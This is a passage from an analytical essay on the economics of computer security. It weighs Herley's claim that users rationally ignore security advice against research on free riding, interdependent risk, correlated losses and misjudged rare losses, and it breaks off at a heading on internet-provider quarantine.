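At $150 the two parties want the same outcome, and each only needs confidence that the other will act. Talking may be enough, because neither has a reason to break an agreement. If they can't talk, a third party could guarantee each of them a little over $50 if it protects and the other doesn't. Protecting would then be the better choice whatever the other did, so both would protect and the guarantor would never have to pay.

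When protection costs $250, talking doesn't help. Each party prefers an agreement to no agreement, but would most like the other to keep the agreement while it breaks it. A party that breaks its promise saves $50 and adds $500 to its neighbour's expected loss. This is free riding, benefiting from others' precautions without paying for one's own, and only a change in the payoffs can stop it. A fine of just over $50 for going unprotected would make protection the better choice for a party whose neighbour protects, and a fine of just over $150 would do so whatever the neighbour does. The fine would have to be permanent, whereas the guarantor in the case where protection costs $150 can leave once both parties have started protecting. Competing AI developers may face either kind of problem.

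The incentive to protect oneself weakens further when there are more than two parties. Someone with n unprotected neighbours, each of whom can pass on harm independently, gains only p(1 − q)ⁿL from protection. On the figures above, this gain is $200 with no unprotected neighbours, $100 with one, $50 with two, about $6 with five and about 20 cents with ten. Kunreuther and Heal noted that the incentive can approach zero as the number of unprotected parties grows. For a household whose risk came mostly from thousands of careless strangers, almost any precaution of this type would fail Herley's private test.

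The same sequence can run in reverse, so that protection by a few parties leads the rest to protect themselves. Suppose three firms face the risks above, and protection costs them $60, $90 and $190 because their systems differ. If nobody protects, protection is worth only $50 to each firm, so nobody buys it and each expects to lose $800. Now suppose the $60 firm gets an $11 subsidy. It buys protection, which raises the value of protection to $100 for the other two, so the $90 firm buys it. Protection is then worth $200 to the last firm, which buys it too. The $11 subsidy has replaced $2,400 of expected losses with $340 of spending on protection.

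Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, work out when differing parties will tip like this from one equilibrium to another. In *Interdependent Security*, a more general treatment with the same title as the earlier article, they prove that the smallest group able to tip everyone from the bad equilibrium to the good one is also the cheapest to persuade. Herley would have advisers concentrate on the people most at risk, who may not be the ones a tipping strategy targets, those whose change of habit would most change other people's.

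If protection costs each firm more than $200, no subsidy to a single firm can get the whole group to protect itself, because a firm gains by dropping out even when all the others protect themselves.

### Whose effort counts

Kunreuther and Heal describe one way in which neighbours affect each other, but there are others. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) distinguishes three ways in which many people's efforts can combine to determine the reliability of one system.

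In the total-effort case, reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. A flood wall works this way if each household adds to its thickness, and so does a network if an attacker has to capture most of its machines one by one. In the weakest-link case, reliability depends on the least effort anyone makes. If each household is responsible for its own stretch of the wall, the water comes in at the lowest stretch. Similarly, one weak password may let an attacker reach everything else in a company network. In the best-shot case, reliability depends only on the greatest effort. For example, a document stays available if at least one server holding a copy survives.

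Varian found that when security depends on the total effort of two people, the one with the higher ratio of benefit to cost makes all the effort. *Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) extended the analysis to any number of identical players. With N players, someone who protects a machine pays the full price but gets only 1/N of the benefit. If an attack would cost each of 100 people an expected $200, one person's protection lowers their own expected loss by $2 and the group's by $200. People acting for themselves will therefore pay at most $2 for protection worth $200 to the group, and the gap grows with the size of the network.

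Weakest-link defences suffer more from distrust than from free riding. The least careful member sets the level of protection for everyone, so nobody gains by doing more than the others, and anyone who did less would suffer along with the rest. The group can therefore settle at any common level of effort, including a poor one. Large groups also find it hard to keep effort high. If each of 100 people has a 1% chance of slipping up, the chance that nobody does is 37%. With 1,000 people it is about one in 23,000. A careful person who knows this has little reason to stay careful, and Grossklags and colleagues conclude that even a rumour of one defector can make everybody give up on protection.

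In the best-shot case, the cheapest solution is for one person to protect fully while the rest do nothing. This is an equilibrium by the usual definition, because no player can gain by changing alone. Grossklags and colleagues claim that the players never reach it, since everyone wants to protect when nobody else does and to stop when somebody else has. That seems too strong, but the players do lack a way to agree on who should protect.

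Grossklags and colleagues also introduce a weakest-target game, in which the result reverses. The attacker hits only the least protected machines, so each player tries to be slightly better protected than the worst. For almost all values of the costs and risks, the players together spend more on protection than is best for the group. The best plan for the group is to leave one machine exposed, ideally a decoy holding nothing valuable, and to spend almost nothing on the others.

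Herley could have used this game to defend his argument, but he didn't. If a precaution only moves an attack from one person to another, taking it harms someone else, while neglecting it harms only the owner. Burglar alarms may work partly like this. The defence fails where attackers take every vulnerable machine they can find, as apparently happens with the botnets described earlier.

### Protection and self-insurance

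People who decide against protection can still prepare for the damage. Grossklags and colleagues distinguish self-protection, which lowers the probability of a loss (installing a firewall, for example), from self-insurance, which lowers the size of the loss (keeping backups). The distinction matters because protection is a public good that also benefits other people on the network, while self-insurance is a private good, since a backup restores only its owner's files.

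In the earlier example, 100 people each expect to lose $200. Suppose protection costs $30 each and backups that cover the entire loss cost $50 each. If all 100 bought protection, nobody would lose anything and each would have spent $30. But a person who spends $30 on protection personally gains only $2 from it, whereas spending $50 on backups saves the buyer the full $200 regardless of what the others do. So everybody buys backups, each person pays $20 more than necessary, and the network stays as easy to attack as before.

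The wasted $20 is less serious than the harm to outsiders. Self-insurance reduces the private benefit of protection without reducing the damage an infected machine can do to strangers. If backups cut the owner's loss in the $5 patch example from $100 to $20, the private benefit of the patch falls from $2 to 40 cents, while its social benefit falls only from $20 to $18.40. Owners who follow the excellent advice to keep good backups therefore become less likely to patch.

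Bank refunds have the same effect on customers, but a bank can make up for it by tightening its own defences. No institution does the same for a home router whose owner would simply replace it if it broke.

### When protection by others makes protection seem unnecessary

In Kunreuther and Heal's model, a party has more reason to protect itself when its neighbours do. Vaccination often works the other way, since a person surrounded by vaccinated people is at less risk and so has less reason to get vaccinated. In *Coordination in Network Security Games*, Lelarge (2012) shows that computer security can follow either pattern, depending on how good the protection is.

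His model treats malware as an epidemic. An unprotected machine has a small probability of catching an infection directly. An infected machine can then infect each machine connected to it, with a lower probability if that machine is protected. Each owner compares the cost of protection with how much it would reduce their risk, given the share of other owners who have already bought it.

Lelarge calls protection strong if a protected machine cannot catch anything from others. In one of his examples, each machine has ten connections on average, the risk of direct infection is 1%, and an infected machine has a 50% chance of infecting each unprotected neighbour. By his equations, an unprotected machine has a 99% chance of infection if no owners protect their machines, 89% if half do, about 14% if four-fifths do and 2% if nine-tenths do. The more owners protect their machines, the less each remaining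 owner gains by doing the same.

Suppose an infection costs $1,000 and strong protection costs $100. Owners will keep buying protection until an unprotected owner's risk of infection falls to 10%, which happens when 81% of them have it. Total costs would be lowest if about 86% had it. Lelarge proves that the market always stops short of the best level, but in this example the shortfall is modest. Because of free riding, owners pay an average of $100 each instead of about $90, whereas they would lose $993 each if nobody bought protection. So selfish choices can get most of the way to the best result when protection works well and people judge the risk correctly.

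Suppose instead that protection is weak, so that a protected machine still has a 10% chance of catching the infection from each infected neighbour, and the other figures stay the same. If nobody else has protection, buying it lowers an owner's risk from 99% to 63%, which is worth about $364. Its value rises to $448 if half the owners have it and about $535 if nearly nine in ten do, then falls steeply because there is little infection left to catch. At a price of $450, nobody will buy it first. But if slightly more than half of the owners already had it, others would follow until about 96% did, and the average loss, including the price, would drop from $993 to $628. Lelarge compares this with the early market for fax machines, which were no use to anyone until enough other people owned one.

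The two patterns differ in whether a careful person can be hurt through a careless one. Patching a computer protected it well against WannaCry because it blocked the worm's method of spreading, so the danger was that some people would free ride on others' patching. NotPetya could also get into patched computers, so the same patch was weak against it, and a company that patched only some of its machines gained little protection.

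Lelarge acknowledges an important limit of his model, which is that attacks are random, while real attackers look for targets that suit them. The model's infection rates are also far higher than any ordinary user faces, so its figures illustrate the mechanism but do not show how large the effect is on the internet.

One of Lelarge's results supports Herley's argument. Extending a theorem by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, Lelarge proves that an owner who considers only their own losses should never spend more than 37% of the expected loss on security. The theorem applies if owners can choose how much to spend and if each further dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the one before. Herley estimated that phishing advice that worked perfectly would be worth at most 33 cents a year to a user. If the theorem's conditions hold, the user should spend at most about 12 cents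 a year on it.

### Why no voluntary scheme always works

If individual incentives lead to too little protection, the obvious remedy is a scheme in which people who benefit from others' protection help pay for it. A good scheme would meet three conditions. It would produce the level of protection that minimises the total cost to everyone. Everyone would join willingly, because they would be no worse off inside the scheme than outside it. And the contributions it collected would cover the rewards it paid out.

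Parinaz Naghizadeh and Mingyan Liu proved that no scheme based on such payments can guarantee all of these conditions in every network. In *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (2015), they explain that this is because nobody can exclude outsiders from the benefits of a safer network. A pay-television company can cut off viewers who don't subscribe, but a person who leaves a security scheme still enjoys most of the safety that the others have paid for.

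One of their proofs uses a star-shaped network, in which a central machine connects to all the others and effort at the centre protects everyone. Suppose there are ten machines, a compromise costs each owner $1,000, and each unit of effort at the centre costs $100 and divides everyone's risk by about 2.7 (the number e, which keeps the algebra simple).

If the central owner decides alone, they buy effort until another unit is no longer worth its $100 cost to them. They spend $230, which lowers everyone's risk to 10%, and the other nine owners spend nothing. Since the effort protects all ten people, the best plan for the group is for the central owner to spend $461, which lowers everyone's risk to 1%. Total costs, including expected losses, then fall from $1,230 to $561.

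However, the central owner's costs rise from $330 to $471, so they need about $140 to agree to the plan. The other nine each save $90 compared with having no scheme, and their combined saving of $810 would more than cover this. But each of them compares joining with staying out while the others go ahead. If one stays out, the remaining members still find it worthwhile to pay for almost the same protection, and the outsider's risk rises only from 1% to 1.11%. Joining is therefore worth just $1.11 to each of the nine. Together they will contribute $10 of the $140, and somebody from outside has to provide the other $130.

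The deficit appears in such a star network once it has three machines, and it grows with the size of the network. Naghizadeh and Liu give a second proof for weakest-link defences, where the deficit also appears in large enough groups.

The Pivotal and Externality mechanisms are two well-known designs for such schemes. The Pivotal mechanism sets payments so that everyone wants to join, but it may run at a loss. Payments in the Externality mechanism always balance, but some people may do better by leaving. Both designs fail in the examples where everyone's effort matters and people depend mainly on themselves. They come closer to working as users become less dependent on one another, but there is then less to gain from a scheme.

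Naghizadeh and Liu show only that no single design works for every network. They also identify cases in which both designs meet all three conditions, including some where users depend more on others' effort than on their own. The proof does not settle what a government can do, because a government can make participation compulsory or add money raised elsewhere. Still, the theorem undermines the hope that users who understood the problem could always solve it through voluntary payments among themselves.

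### When everyone runs the same software

This section has so far assumed that each party faces a separate risk. But many machines run the same software and so share its flaws. Losses that hit many parties at once because of a shared cause are called correlated losses.

If a million machines each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent, about 10,000 will fail. The number will rarely differ from that by more than a few hundred, because the standard deviation is about 100. Suppose instead that all the machines share one flaw, and that each year there is a 1% chance that an attacker finds it and uses it on every machine. The average is still 10,000 failures a year, but in 99 years out of 100 no machines fail, and in the other year all million do.

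Herley's calculation gives the same result in these two worlds. Each owner's expected loss is 1% of H in both, so an owner who compares it with the effort cost will make the same decision. For society the two are very different, partly because a million simultaneous failures cost more than a hundred times as much as 10,000 failures. If 10,000 technicians can each repair one machine a day, they can deal with an ordinary year's failures almost as they occur. After a million simultaneous failures they would need 100 days, and the average owner would wait about 50. A hospital that would normally send its patients to another may also find that the other has the same problem, as some English hospitals did during WannaCry.

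The correlation raises H, because a broken machine harms its owner more when everyone else's is broken too. It also makes insurance harder. An insurer of a million independent machines that sets aside money for 10,300 failures will run short about once in 700 years. With the common flaw, it will run short once in a century, and when it does, it will need nearly a hundred times what it set aside.

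People have good reasons for choosing popular software. It is compatible with what their friends and colleagues use, it is easier to get help with, and more people are looking for its flaws. But each person who chooses it very slightly increases the number of computers that could fail together, and other people bear the consequences, even if that person installs every update on time.

Sharing software helps defenders too. When a million machines share a flaw, the supplier can protect them all with one patch, whereas a different flaw in each would require a million repairs. The benefit depends on owners installing the patch and on the supplier keeping attackers out of the update system, which the makers of M.E.Doc failed to do before NotPetya.

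### Why most careless people come to no harm

All these models predict serious trouble from neglect, yet most people who neglect security get through the year unharmed. If security depends on the weakest link, and nearly everyone has weak links, why do attackers leave so many people alone? *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2013) offers an explanation that is also the best available defence of the rational-rejection thesis against the arguments of this section.

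*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* argues that an attacker who targets millions of people faces the sum of everyone's efforts, not one person's weakest link. The attack must be profitable on average across everyone targeted, including those on whom it fails. Knowing the name of someone's dog, for example, may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield. So although a dog's name makes a bad password, using one rarely leads to theft.

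In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley argues that the usual picture of a determined attacker who tries everything against one victim cannot apply to two billion internet users. Even two million attackers would each have a thousand users to deal with. Criminals therefore depend on attacks whose cost barely rises with the number of targets, such as spam and self-spreading programs. Attacks that need separate work on each victim are profitable only if the criminal can tell in advance which victims are worth the effort.

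Criminals have trouble finding good targets when those targets are rare. Suppose that one person in 100 is worth attacking, and that 90% of the people a criminal's clues point to are good targets. If only one person in 100,000 is worth attacking, the same clues are right less than 1% of the time. (Herley's figure is 0.09%, but he gets it from an approximation that doesn't hold for clues this accurate. The exact answer is nearly 0.9%.) Most of the good targets escape because the criminal would go broke looking for them.

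Even a successful break-in is hard to turn into money. Banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves need accomplices to move the money on before the bank notices. Herley cites an estimate that a botnet responsible for a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners $2.7 million. He also cites a market where criminals pay $100 to $180 per thousand compromised machines in developed countries, or 10 to 18 cents each.

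This account of the risk to users themselves is persuasive, and it explains Herley's low values of p, which previously had no explanation. It also bears on harm to third parties, because a machine that no criminal attacks won't be used to harm strangers either. The earlier estimate that botnets reach perhaps one American adult in 200 fits this account well.

But a compromised machine may do many times more damage to others than the 18 cents it is worth to a criminal. Even the lower of the earlier rough estimates, $10 of harm per device, is more than fifty times that price. Low prices also make large attacks affordable. At 10 to 18 cents each, a criminal could have bought a million compromised machines for between $100,000 and $180,000.

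Florêncio and Herley's description of the defence is also a problem for Herley's original thesis. A defence that depends on the sum of everybody's effort is Varian's total-effort case, in which each person gets only a tiny share of the benefit of their own care and free riding is at its worst. Careless users escape partly because enough other people are careful to keep mass attacks barely profitable. Suppose a criminal needs one attempt in 20 to succeed. If one person in 10,000 is a suitable victim, the criminal needs clues that are 500 times more common among suitable victims than among other people. If neglect spreads until one person in 1,000 is suitable, clues that are 50 times more common are enough. Each person who becomes careless therefore makes everyone else slightly more worth attacking.

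How much this matters depends on the precaution. Someone who uses a dog's name in a password despite the rule against it adds almost nothing to the general danger, because attacks that rely on guessing it aren't profitable anyway. Herley's case for ignoring such advice still holds. Spam, worms and the automatic scanning that builds botnets are different because they reach everybody cheaply. Herley writes in the later paper that such attacks are poor candidates for neglect and that "everyone needs to defend against them." These attacks also do most of the harm to third parties.

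The whole argument also assumes that attackers want a profit, and Herley applies it only to attacks for money. The Russian military hackers behind the router campaign and NotPetya didn't need to make money from each machine. The cost of reaching each additional careless owner still limits such attackers, but having nothing worth stealing doesn't protect an owner from them.

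## Do people misjudge rare, large losses?

A person might be wrong to neglect their computer's security even if the computer could never harm anybody else. Under the arguments about botnets and free riding, users may judge their own interest correctly, and any mistake they make is at other people's expense. A separate objection is that users skip precautions that would benefit them, because the losses they would bear are so rare that they don't seem real.

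### Why Herley trusts users more than experts

In Herley's view, the experts are the ones who misjudge. A specialist who warns against a careless habit usually describes what happens to a victim, who loses H. The average user's expected loss is only p × H, so the warning overstates the average harm by a factor of 1/p. For phishing, where p is 0.37%, that factor is 270. For certificate warnings, where Herley put p close to zero, it is very large. The specialist describes a criminal intercepting the connection and stealing the victim's money, but the average user clicks through a few annoying warnings without being harmed.

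Herley believes that users respond to the average harm because that is what they experience. Most people reuse weak passwords without apparent ill effect, and they collectively learn that "ignoring some threats brings little actual harm". Experts can't prove them wrong, since for most attacks they don't know how many people fall victim. In Dark Reading's *End Users Buck Security Advice For Economic Reasons*, he contrasted password rules with the advice not to drive after six beers, for which experts do have data.

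His demand for data is reasonable, but his term "worst case" is misleading. H is what an ordinary victim loses, and some victims lose far more, which is why the mean loss in Gartner's phishing survey was far above the median. An average over all users also hides the difference between a threat that costs many people a little and one that costs a few people nearly everything they own.

Bruce Schneier, then chief security technology officer at BT, also defended users in the Dark Reading article. "None of this is irrational," he said, adding that many of the threats "aren't salient". The second remark could support either side. A threat may attract little attention because it does minor harm or because few people have encountered it yet.

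### What a quiet decade teaches

Suppose a careless habit carries a 0.1% chance each year of losing $50,000. The chance of avoiding that loss for ten years is 0.999^10, or about 99%. So about 99 people in 100 can keep the habit for a decade without experiencing the loss that would show them the risk.

If the yearly risk were 1% instead, 90% of people would still go ten years without a loss. That outcome is therefore almost equally likely at either risk, so people who rely on their own experience can't tell an expected loss of $50 a year from one of $500. Other people's experience helps a little. Someone who would hear about any loss among 50 acquaintances has a 39% chance of hearing about at least one in ten years at the lower risk, though embarrassment may keep some victims quiet. Experience is even less useful for judging a disaster that has never happened, such as a catastrophic AI accident.

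Herley could answer that a crowd knows more than its members, which is true in the sense that the average guess can be right when every individual guess is wrong. If 1,000 people each estimate a 0.1% annual risk from their own last ten years, about 990 will guess zero, and the ten or so who lost the money once will guess 10%. The average guess is 0.1%, which is correct.

But people act on their own guesses. A precaution that removes the risk completely is worth $50 a year to each of them, yet the same 990 people refuse it whether it costs $20 a year, and is worth buying, or $80, and isn't. An observer who sees 99% of people reject the precaution can't tell from this whether they are right, so here too users' behaviour is weak evidence for Herley.

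### Evidence from insurance and the laboratory

Howard Kunreuther and his colleagues surveyed American homeowners in areas prone to floods and earthquakes for *Disaster Insurance Protection* (1978). Many had no insurance, although the federal government heavily subsidised flood cover. Kunreuther concluded that people often treat a probability below some threshold as zero, so they never consider how large the loss would be.

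Laboratory results at first seem to show the opposite of neglect. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a certain loss of 5 and a 0.1% chance of losing 5,000. The two are equal on average, and 83% chose the certain loss. A dislike of risk would explain that choice, but not why 72% also preferred a 0.1% chance of winning 5,000 to a certain gain of 5. People appear to give a probability of 0.1% more weight than it deserves, which would explain why they buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

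In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found that the two sets of results differ because of how people learn the odds. Participants chose between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Some read the odds. Others learned about them by pressing two buttons as many times as they liked before choosing, with each press showing one random outcome. Of those who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss. Only 28% of those who pressed the buttons did, so most risked the rare, large loss.

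Most participants stopped early, typically after about 15 presses in all. Someone who presses the risky button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the large loss. Dirk Wulff and colleagues (2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description–Experience Gap*. They found the same difference, and its largest cause was that people drew too few samples to see the rare outcome. A smaller difference remained even when there was almost no sampling error.

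Security advice reaches people as a description, so a vivid warning may alarm them more than it should. Later they learn from experience, and someone who has dismissed fifty certificate warnings without harm has in effect sampled the risk fifty times and seen no loss. The same person can therefore be too cautious at first and not cautious enough later, whatever the true size of the risk.

### Risk aversion without any mistake

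Even someone who knows the odds exactly may reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster, because losing $10,000 hurts a household more when it has little else. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, in which a person's wellbeing rises with the logarithm of their wealth. Halving someone's wealth then hurts equally whether they start rich or poor.

Take a person with $60,000 who faces a 0.1% chance of losing $50,000. The most they should pay to remove the risk is the payment x that leaves them as well off as facing it:

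ln(60,000 − x) = 0.999 × ln(60,000) + 0.001 × ln(10,000)

The solution is x ≈ $107, more than twice the expected loss of $50. The same calculation for other losses shows that the difference depends on how much of the person's wealth is at stake.

| Possible loss, at a 0.1% chance | Expected loss | Worth paying, with $60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| $10,000 | $10 | $10.94 |
| $30,000 | $30 | $41.57 |
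| $50,000 | $50 | $107 |
| $59,000 | $59 | $245 |

Risk aversion makes practically no difference to Herley's phishing figures. With a 0.37% chance of losing $200, it adds about a tenth of a cent to an expected loss of 74 cents. For larger losses, it can change whether a precaution is worth taking. A minute a day costs $88 a year at his rate, so a one-minute daily check that removed the 0.1% risk of losing $50,000 would fail his test but still be worth doing for the person with $60,000. For somebody with $600,000, avoiding the same risk is worth only about $52 a year, so the check is not worth doing.

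Insurance removes most of the effect, and bank refunds are a kind of insurance. If a customer is liable for at most $50, the bank bears the rest of the loss in the last row of the table. The argument from risk aversion therefore applies only to large losses that nobody refunds.

Rare, large losses occur in consumer fraud. Consumers reported losing about $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, according to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025). About 38% of the 2.6 million reports involved a loss. The average loss was therefore more than $12,000, but the median was about $500, so a small share of the victims must have lost most of the money. Investment scams accounted for $5.7 billion. Victims of these scams usually send the money themselves, and the federal rule that limits liability for unauthorised withdrawals generally doesn't cover payments that the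 customer made.

Those figures come from people who chose to complain, so the average may partly reflect unverified claims, which is why Herley and Florêncio preferred the median. The figures are also weak evidence about passwords or updates, because much of this fraud works by persuasion, and a person with perfect passwords can still wire their savings to a criminal. The advice most likely to prevent the largest losses may be advice that Herley never examined, such as phoning a known number before making a large transfer.

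### A bank account with known odds

The experiment by Redmiles and colleagues, introduced in the first section, is the most direct test of whether people weigh security sensibly. Participants played for five days. Some began with $5 and lost it if they failed to log in every day, while others began with $1 and earned another $1 a day up to $5. A program "hacked" accounts at random, emptying them at a stated risk of 1%, 20% or 50%. Participants could accept a text-message code that would stop either 50% or 90% of the attacks, and they knew which. They also knew the hacking was artificial, but they kept whatever money was left.

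Redmiles and colleagues counted a choice as optimal if it left the participant better off, with their time valued at $4.97 an hour. A code that halved a 1% chance of losing $5 was worth 2.5 cents, or 18 seconds of time. A code that removed 90% of a 50% chance was worth $2.25, or 27 minutes. Accepting the code was therefore always a mistake at the lowest risk, and declining it was always a mistake at the highest.

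| Risk | Optimal choices, first round | Optimal choices, second round | Direction of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 33% | 46% | Too much security |
| Middle | 48% | 58% | Either |
| Highest | 63% | 75% | Too little security |

The paper's introduction gives higher figures for the middle range, 58% and 69%, but the table's figures agree better with the paper's overall rates of correct choices, 48% in the first round and 58% in the second. Neither overall rate is impressive, since a participant choosing yes or no at random would have been correct half of the time.

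By this calculation, two-thirds of the people at the lowest risk protected themselves when they shouldn't have. Prospect theory predicts this for a small probability that people have read about, and it is the opposite of the neglect that Herley set out to explain. Some people may also have valued peace of mind, which the calculation leaves out.

The result deserves some caution for two reasons. Taken literally, the first-round rates mean that 67% of people accepted the code at the lowest risk and 63% at the highest, but the paper reports that a higher stated risk made acceptance more likely. The calculation also counts the risk only once, although the program ran every evening. If the 1% applied each night, halving it was worth about 12 cents, and a participant who could manage the codes in under a minute and a half was right to accept them.

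Habit explained more of people's second-round choices than risk did. People who accepted the code in the first round had 83 times the odds of accepting it in the second, even though Redmiles and colleagues randomly reassigned the risks between rounds. The first choice explained about 35% of the variation in the second. The stated risks and the way participants received their money explained 15% of the variation in first-round choices and an additional 9% in the second round. People who began with the whole $5 were more inclined to protect it than people who had to earn it, although both groups had the same amount at stake and an expected-loss calculation would treat them alike.

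Still, choices improved in the second round at every level of risk. The low-risk group became less cautious and the high-risk group more cautious, which is consistent with learning. Participants could learn from a payout within five days, which ordinary users don't get.

### What people will accept a dollar for

Herley's inequality can also be applied in reverse, by asking how little money would persuade people to take a risk rather than what they will do to avoid one. Christin, Egelman and colleagues (2011) did this in *It's All About The Benjamins*. They offered workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, the chance to "get paid to do nothing" by downloading a program and running it for an hour. The workers saw a consent form for a research project, but nobody told them what the program did, and the project didn't appear on any university website. The program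 was harmless, though the workers had no way of checking.

The payment rose each week. Between 20% and 22% of the people who viewed the job ran the program when it paid one, five or ten cents, 36% ran it for 50 cents, and 43% ran it for a dollar. Half of the downloads made newer versions of Windows show a message asking for administrator access, but the message made no measurable difference. In a follow-up survey of 513 people who had run the program, about 70% understood that running unknown programs from the site was dangerous.

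If malicious software would cost its victim $200, accepting $1 to run a program is worthwhile only if the chance that it is malicious is below one in 200. For a payment of one cent, the chance must be below one in 20,000. Hardly anyone could have known that the risk was so small. Christin and colleagues conclude that users attach no significant economic value to their computers' security. They suggest that an immediate payment outweighed a remote harm, and that the job looked easy compared with others on the site.

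Some of their data supports Herley more than this conclusion suggests. Participants who ran the program for 50 cents or more rated the danger at 2.92 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.43 for those who accepted 10 cents or less. People who saw more danger apparently wanted more money, as they would if they were weighing the risk against the payment. About 40% of those surveyed came from India, where a dollar buys more, and workers may reasonably have taken the consent form as a sign of safety. The percentages also exclude people who saw the payment in the listing and didn't open the task.

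Other evidence in the study suggests that participants had little basis for judging the risk. In online forums, workers called the job legitimate because it paid on time and their antivirus software hadn't flagged the program, though neither fact showed that the program was safe. Christin and colleagues estimated from the names of running programs that at least 16% of the 965 participating machines already had malware. Infection was therefore common, but harm that an owner would notice was presumably much rarer.

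Those owners can't learn from infections they don't notice, which is a different problem from never having been infected. If an infection never harms the owner, they lose nothing by not knowing about it, and Herley is right about H. But if the program is there to record a bank password, the loss is only delayed, even if the owner has gone years without trouble.

Infected machines were slightly more common among people with security software (17.6%) than among people without it (11.6%). Christin and colleagues suggest that protection may encourage people to take more risks, as some economists have argued about car safety rules. But the relationship was weak, and infections may instead have led people to install the software.

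### What people think attackers want

People judge a risk by their picture of who might attack them and why, as well as by odds and past losses. Rick Wash interviewed 33 home computer users for *Folk Models of Home Computer Security* (2010) and identified eight such pictures, four of viruses and four of hackers. Some people thought of a virus as badly written software that a person has to download and run, so they thought careful downloading was enough protection. Some thought of hackers as young vandals showing off, and others as burglars looking for financial information. Others believed that criminals pursue only "big fish", rich or important people, and saw no reason to protect themselves.

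Each belief makes some advice look pointless, so a person can reason well from a mistaken premise and reject that advice. This weakens the claim that people who reject advice understand the risk. It does less to weaken the claim that rejecting advice is the better choice, because some of the folk models are partly true. Florêncio and Herley later argued that criminals can't profitably attack ordinary victims one at a time, which is close to the "big fish" view.

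That view is wrong about botnets, whose operators scan for any vulnerable machine. Wash noted that botnets exploit this gap in people's beliefs. Computer owners already have little reason to prevent harm to strangers, and their mistake about their own risk adds to that harm.

### Which mistakes help Herley

The rational-rejection thesis claims that users are better off refusing most security advice, and that they refuse it because they understand the risks. Users' mistakes about risk affect these claims differently. A user who has never thought about phishing and ignores web addresses out of boredom is a counterexample to the second claim but not the first, because the minute a day needed to check addresses would still be worth far more than the losses it prevented.

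People's tendency to overweight risks described to them strengthens the first claim. If vivid warnings lead people at low risk to protect themselves too much, as apparently happened in the bank experiment, advice wastes even more effort than Herley calculated, and specialists who dwell on what happens to victims add to the waste. But the same tendency weakens the second claim, because an overcautious crowd isn't wise either.

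The case for neglecting security is weaker when people ignore a risk they have never met, but only where the precaution takes little effort and the loss would be large and unrefunded. A text-message code on an email account that can reset a person's other passwords may be such a precaution. Suppose it takes ten minutes to set up and ten seconds a week to use, which is about $4.50 worth of time in the first year at Herley's rate. If it removes a 0.1% yearly chance of disaster, it is worth using once the disaster would cost about $4,500, and someone with small savings should use it to avoid even a smaller loss. Many people don't bother, but that isn't evidence against the code, since nearly all of them would have come to no harm either way.

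Whether a precaution is worth using also varies from user to user. Redmiles and colleagues calculated when a code that halves the risk of theft would be worth using for online workers who log in weekly. The yearly risk would have to reach 1.5% for someone with $741 in the account and 21% for someone with $52. Users know roughly what they have to lose, which experts usually don't. But users can't learn a 1.5% risk from their own years without a theft, and Herley is right that experts have rarely measured it for them.

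## Who can reduce the harm more cheaply than users can?

Harm to strangers, free riding and mistakes about rare losses are all reasons to want more protection than users choose for themselves, but they don't show that users should supply it. Herley could accept all three objections and still argue that another hour of users' attention is a poor way to fight botnets if a manufacturer or an internet provider can do it for less. The strength of that argument depends partly on how well users' own efforts work, which experts had rarely measured when he wrote.

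### Does following the advice help?

For *Measuring Security Practices*, DeKoven and colleagues monitored the traffic of 15,291 laptops and desktop computers on a university's residential network from June to December 2018. They inferred from it which programs each computer ran, how soon it downloaded updates and what kinds of website its user visited. A system that recognises the traffic of known malware identified 4.5% of the computers as compromised over the six months.

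Attackers had compromised computers running Tor, a program that hides its user's location, 2 to 3.5 times as often as computers without it. The rate was also higher among people who used file-sharing networks or the email program Thunderbird, and among those who visited many websites, especially gaming sites. Attackers had compromised 7% of Windows computers and 1.9% of Macs.

The practices experts recommend made much less difference. On Windows, 7% of computers with antivirus software had a security incident, compared with 4% of those without it. Compromised Macs had installed updates after a median of 14 days and clean Macs after 16, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Among Chrome and Firefox users, the clean computers were slower to update.

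The comparison by DeKoven and colleagues cannot show what the advice is worth, although it looks like good evidence for the rational-rejection thesis and they quote Herley's remark that the benefit of such advice is "largely speculative or moot". An attack can make people more careful, for example. Compromised computers took an average of 18.9 days to install Chrome updates before the incident and 14.2 days after it. Windows computers, compromised or not, typically downloaded updates on the day of release, so there were few slow ones for comparison. A careful majority may also have protected the careless, as in Lelarge's epidemic model, and comparing the two groups would miss that effect.

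Most of the people on the network were undergraduates, and DeKoven and colleagues relied on a single detection system. They also mention two earlier studies, one of 5,000 computers and one of more than 600,000 company machines, that did link poor updating to infection. They left out phones, cameras and other household devices, so their results don't apply to the equipment that Mirai and its successors hijack. It seems that careful habits have a small or hard-to-detect benefit for people who already get updates automatically, and that a defence against botnets should not rely on those habits alone.

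### The least-cost avoider

Legal scholars call the party able to prevent a harm most cheaply the least-cost avoider. The idea comes from Guido Calabresi's work on the law of accidents, and it separates who should act from who is to blame. If the law makes the least-cost avoider bear the cost of the harm, that party will prevent the harm whenever prevention costs less, and nobody else has to act.

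If a manufacturer sells a million cameras with the same factory password and every owner spends ten minutes changing it, the owners' time is worth about $2.4 million at Herley's rate of $14.50 an hour. The manufacturer could instead give each camera its own password and print it on the label. If that costs ten cents a camera, the total is $100,000, and it also protects the cameras of owners who would never have changed the password. Buyers may end up paying the ten cents through a higher price, but that is much less than the $2.40 that ten minutes of their time is worth.

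Herley's critics can accept this and still keep their point about strangers, because a secure camera has the same social benefit whoever secures it. This also fits van Eeten and Bauer's reluctance to blame owners for what criminals do with their machines.

### Quarantine by internet providers

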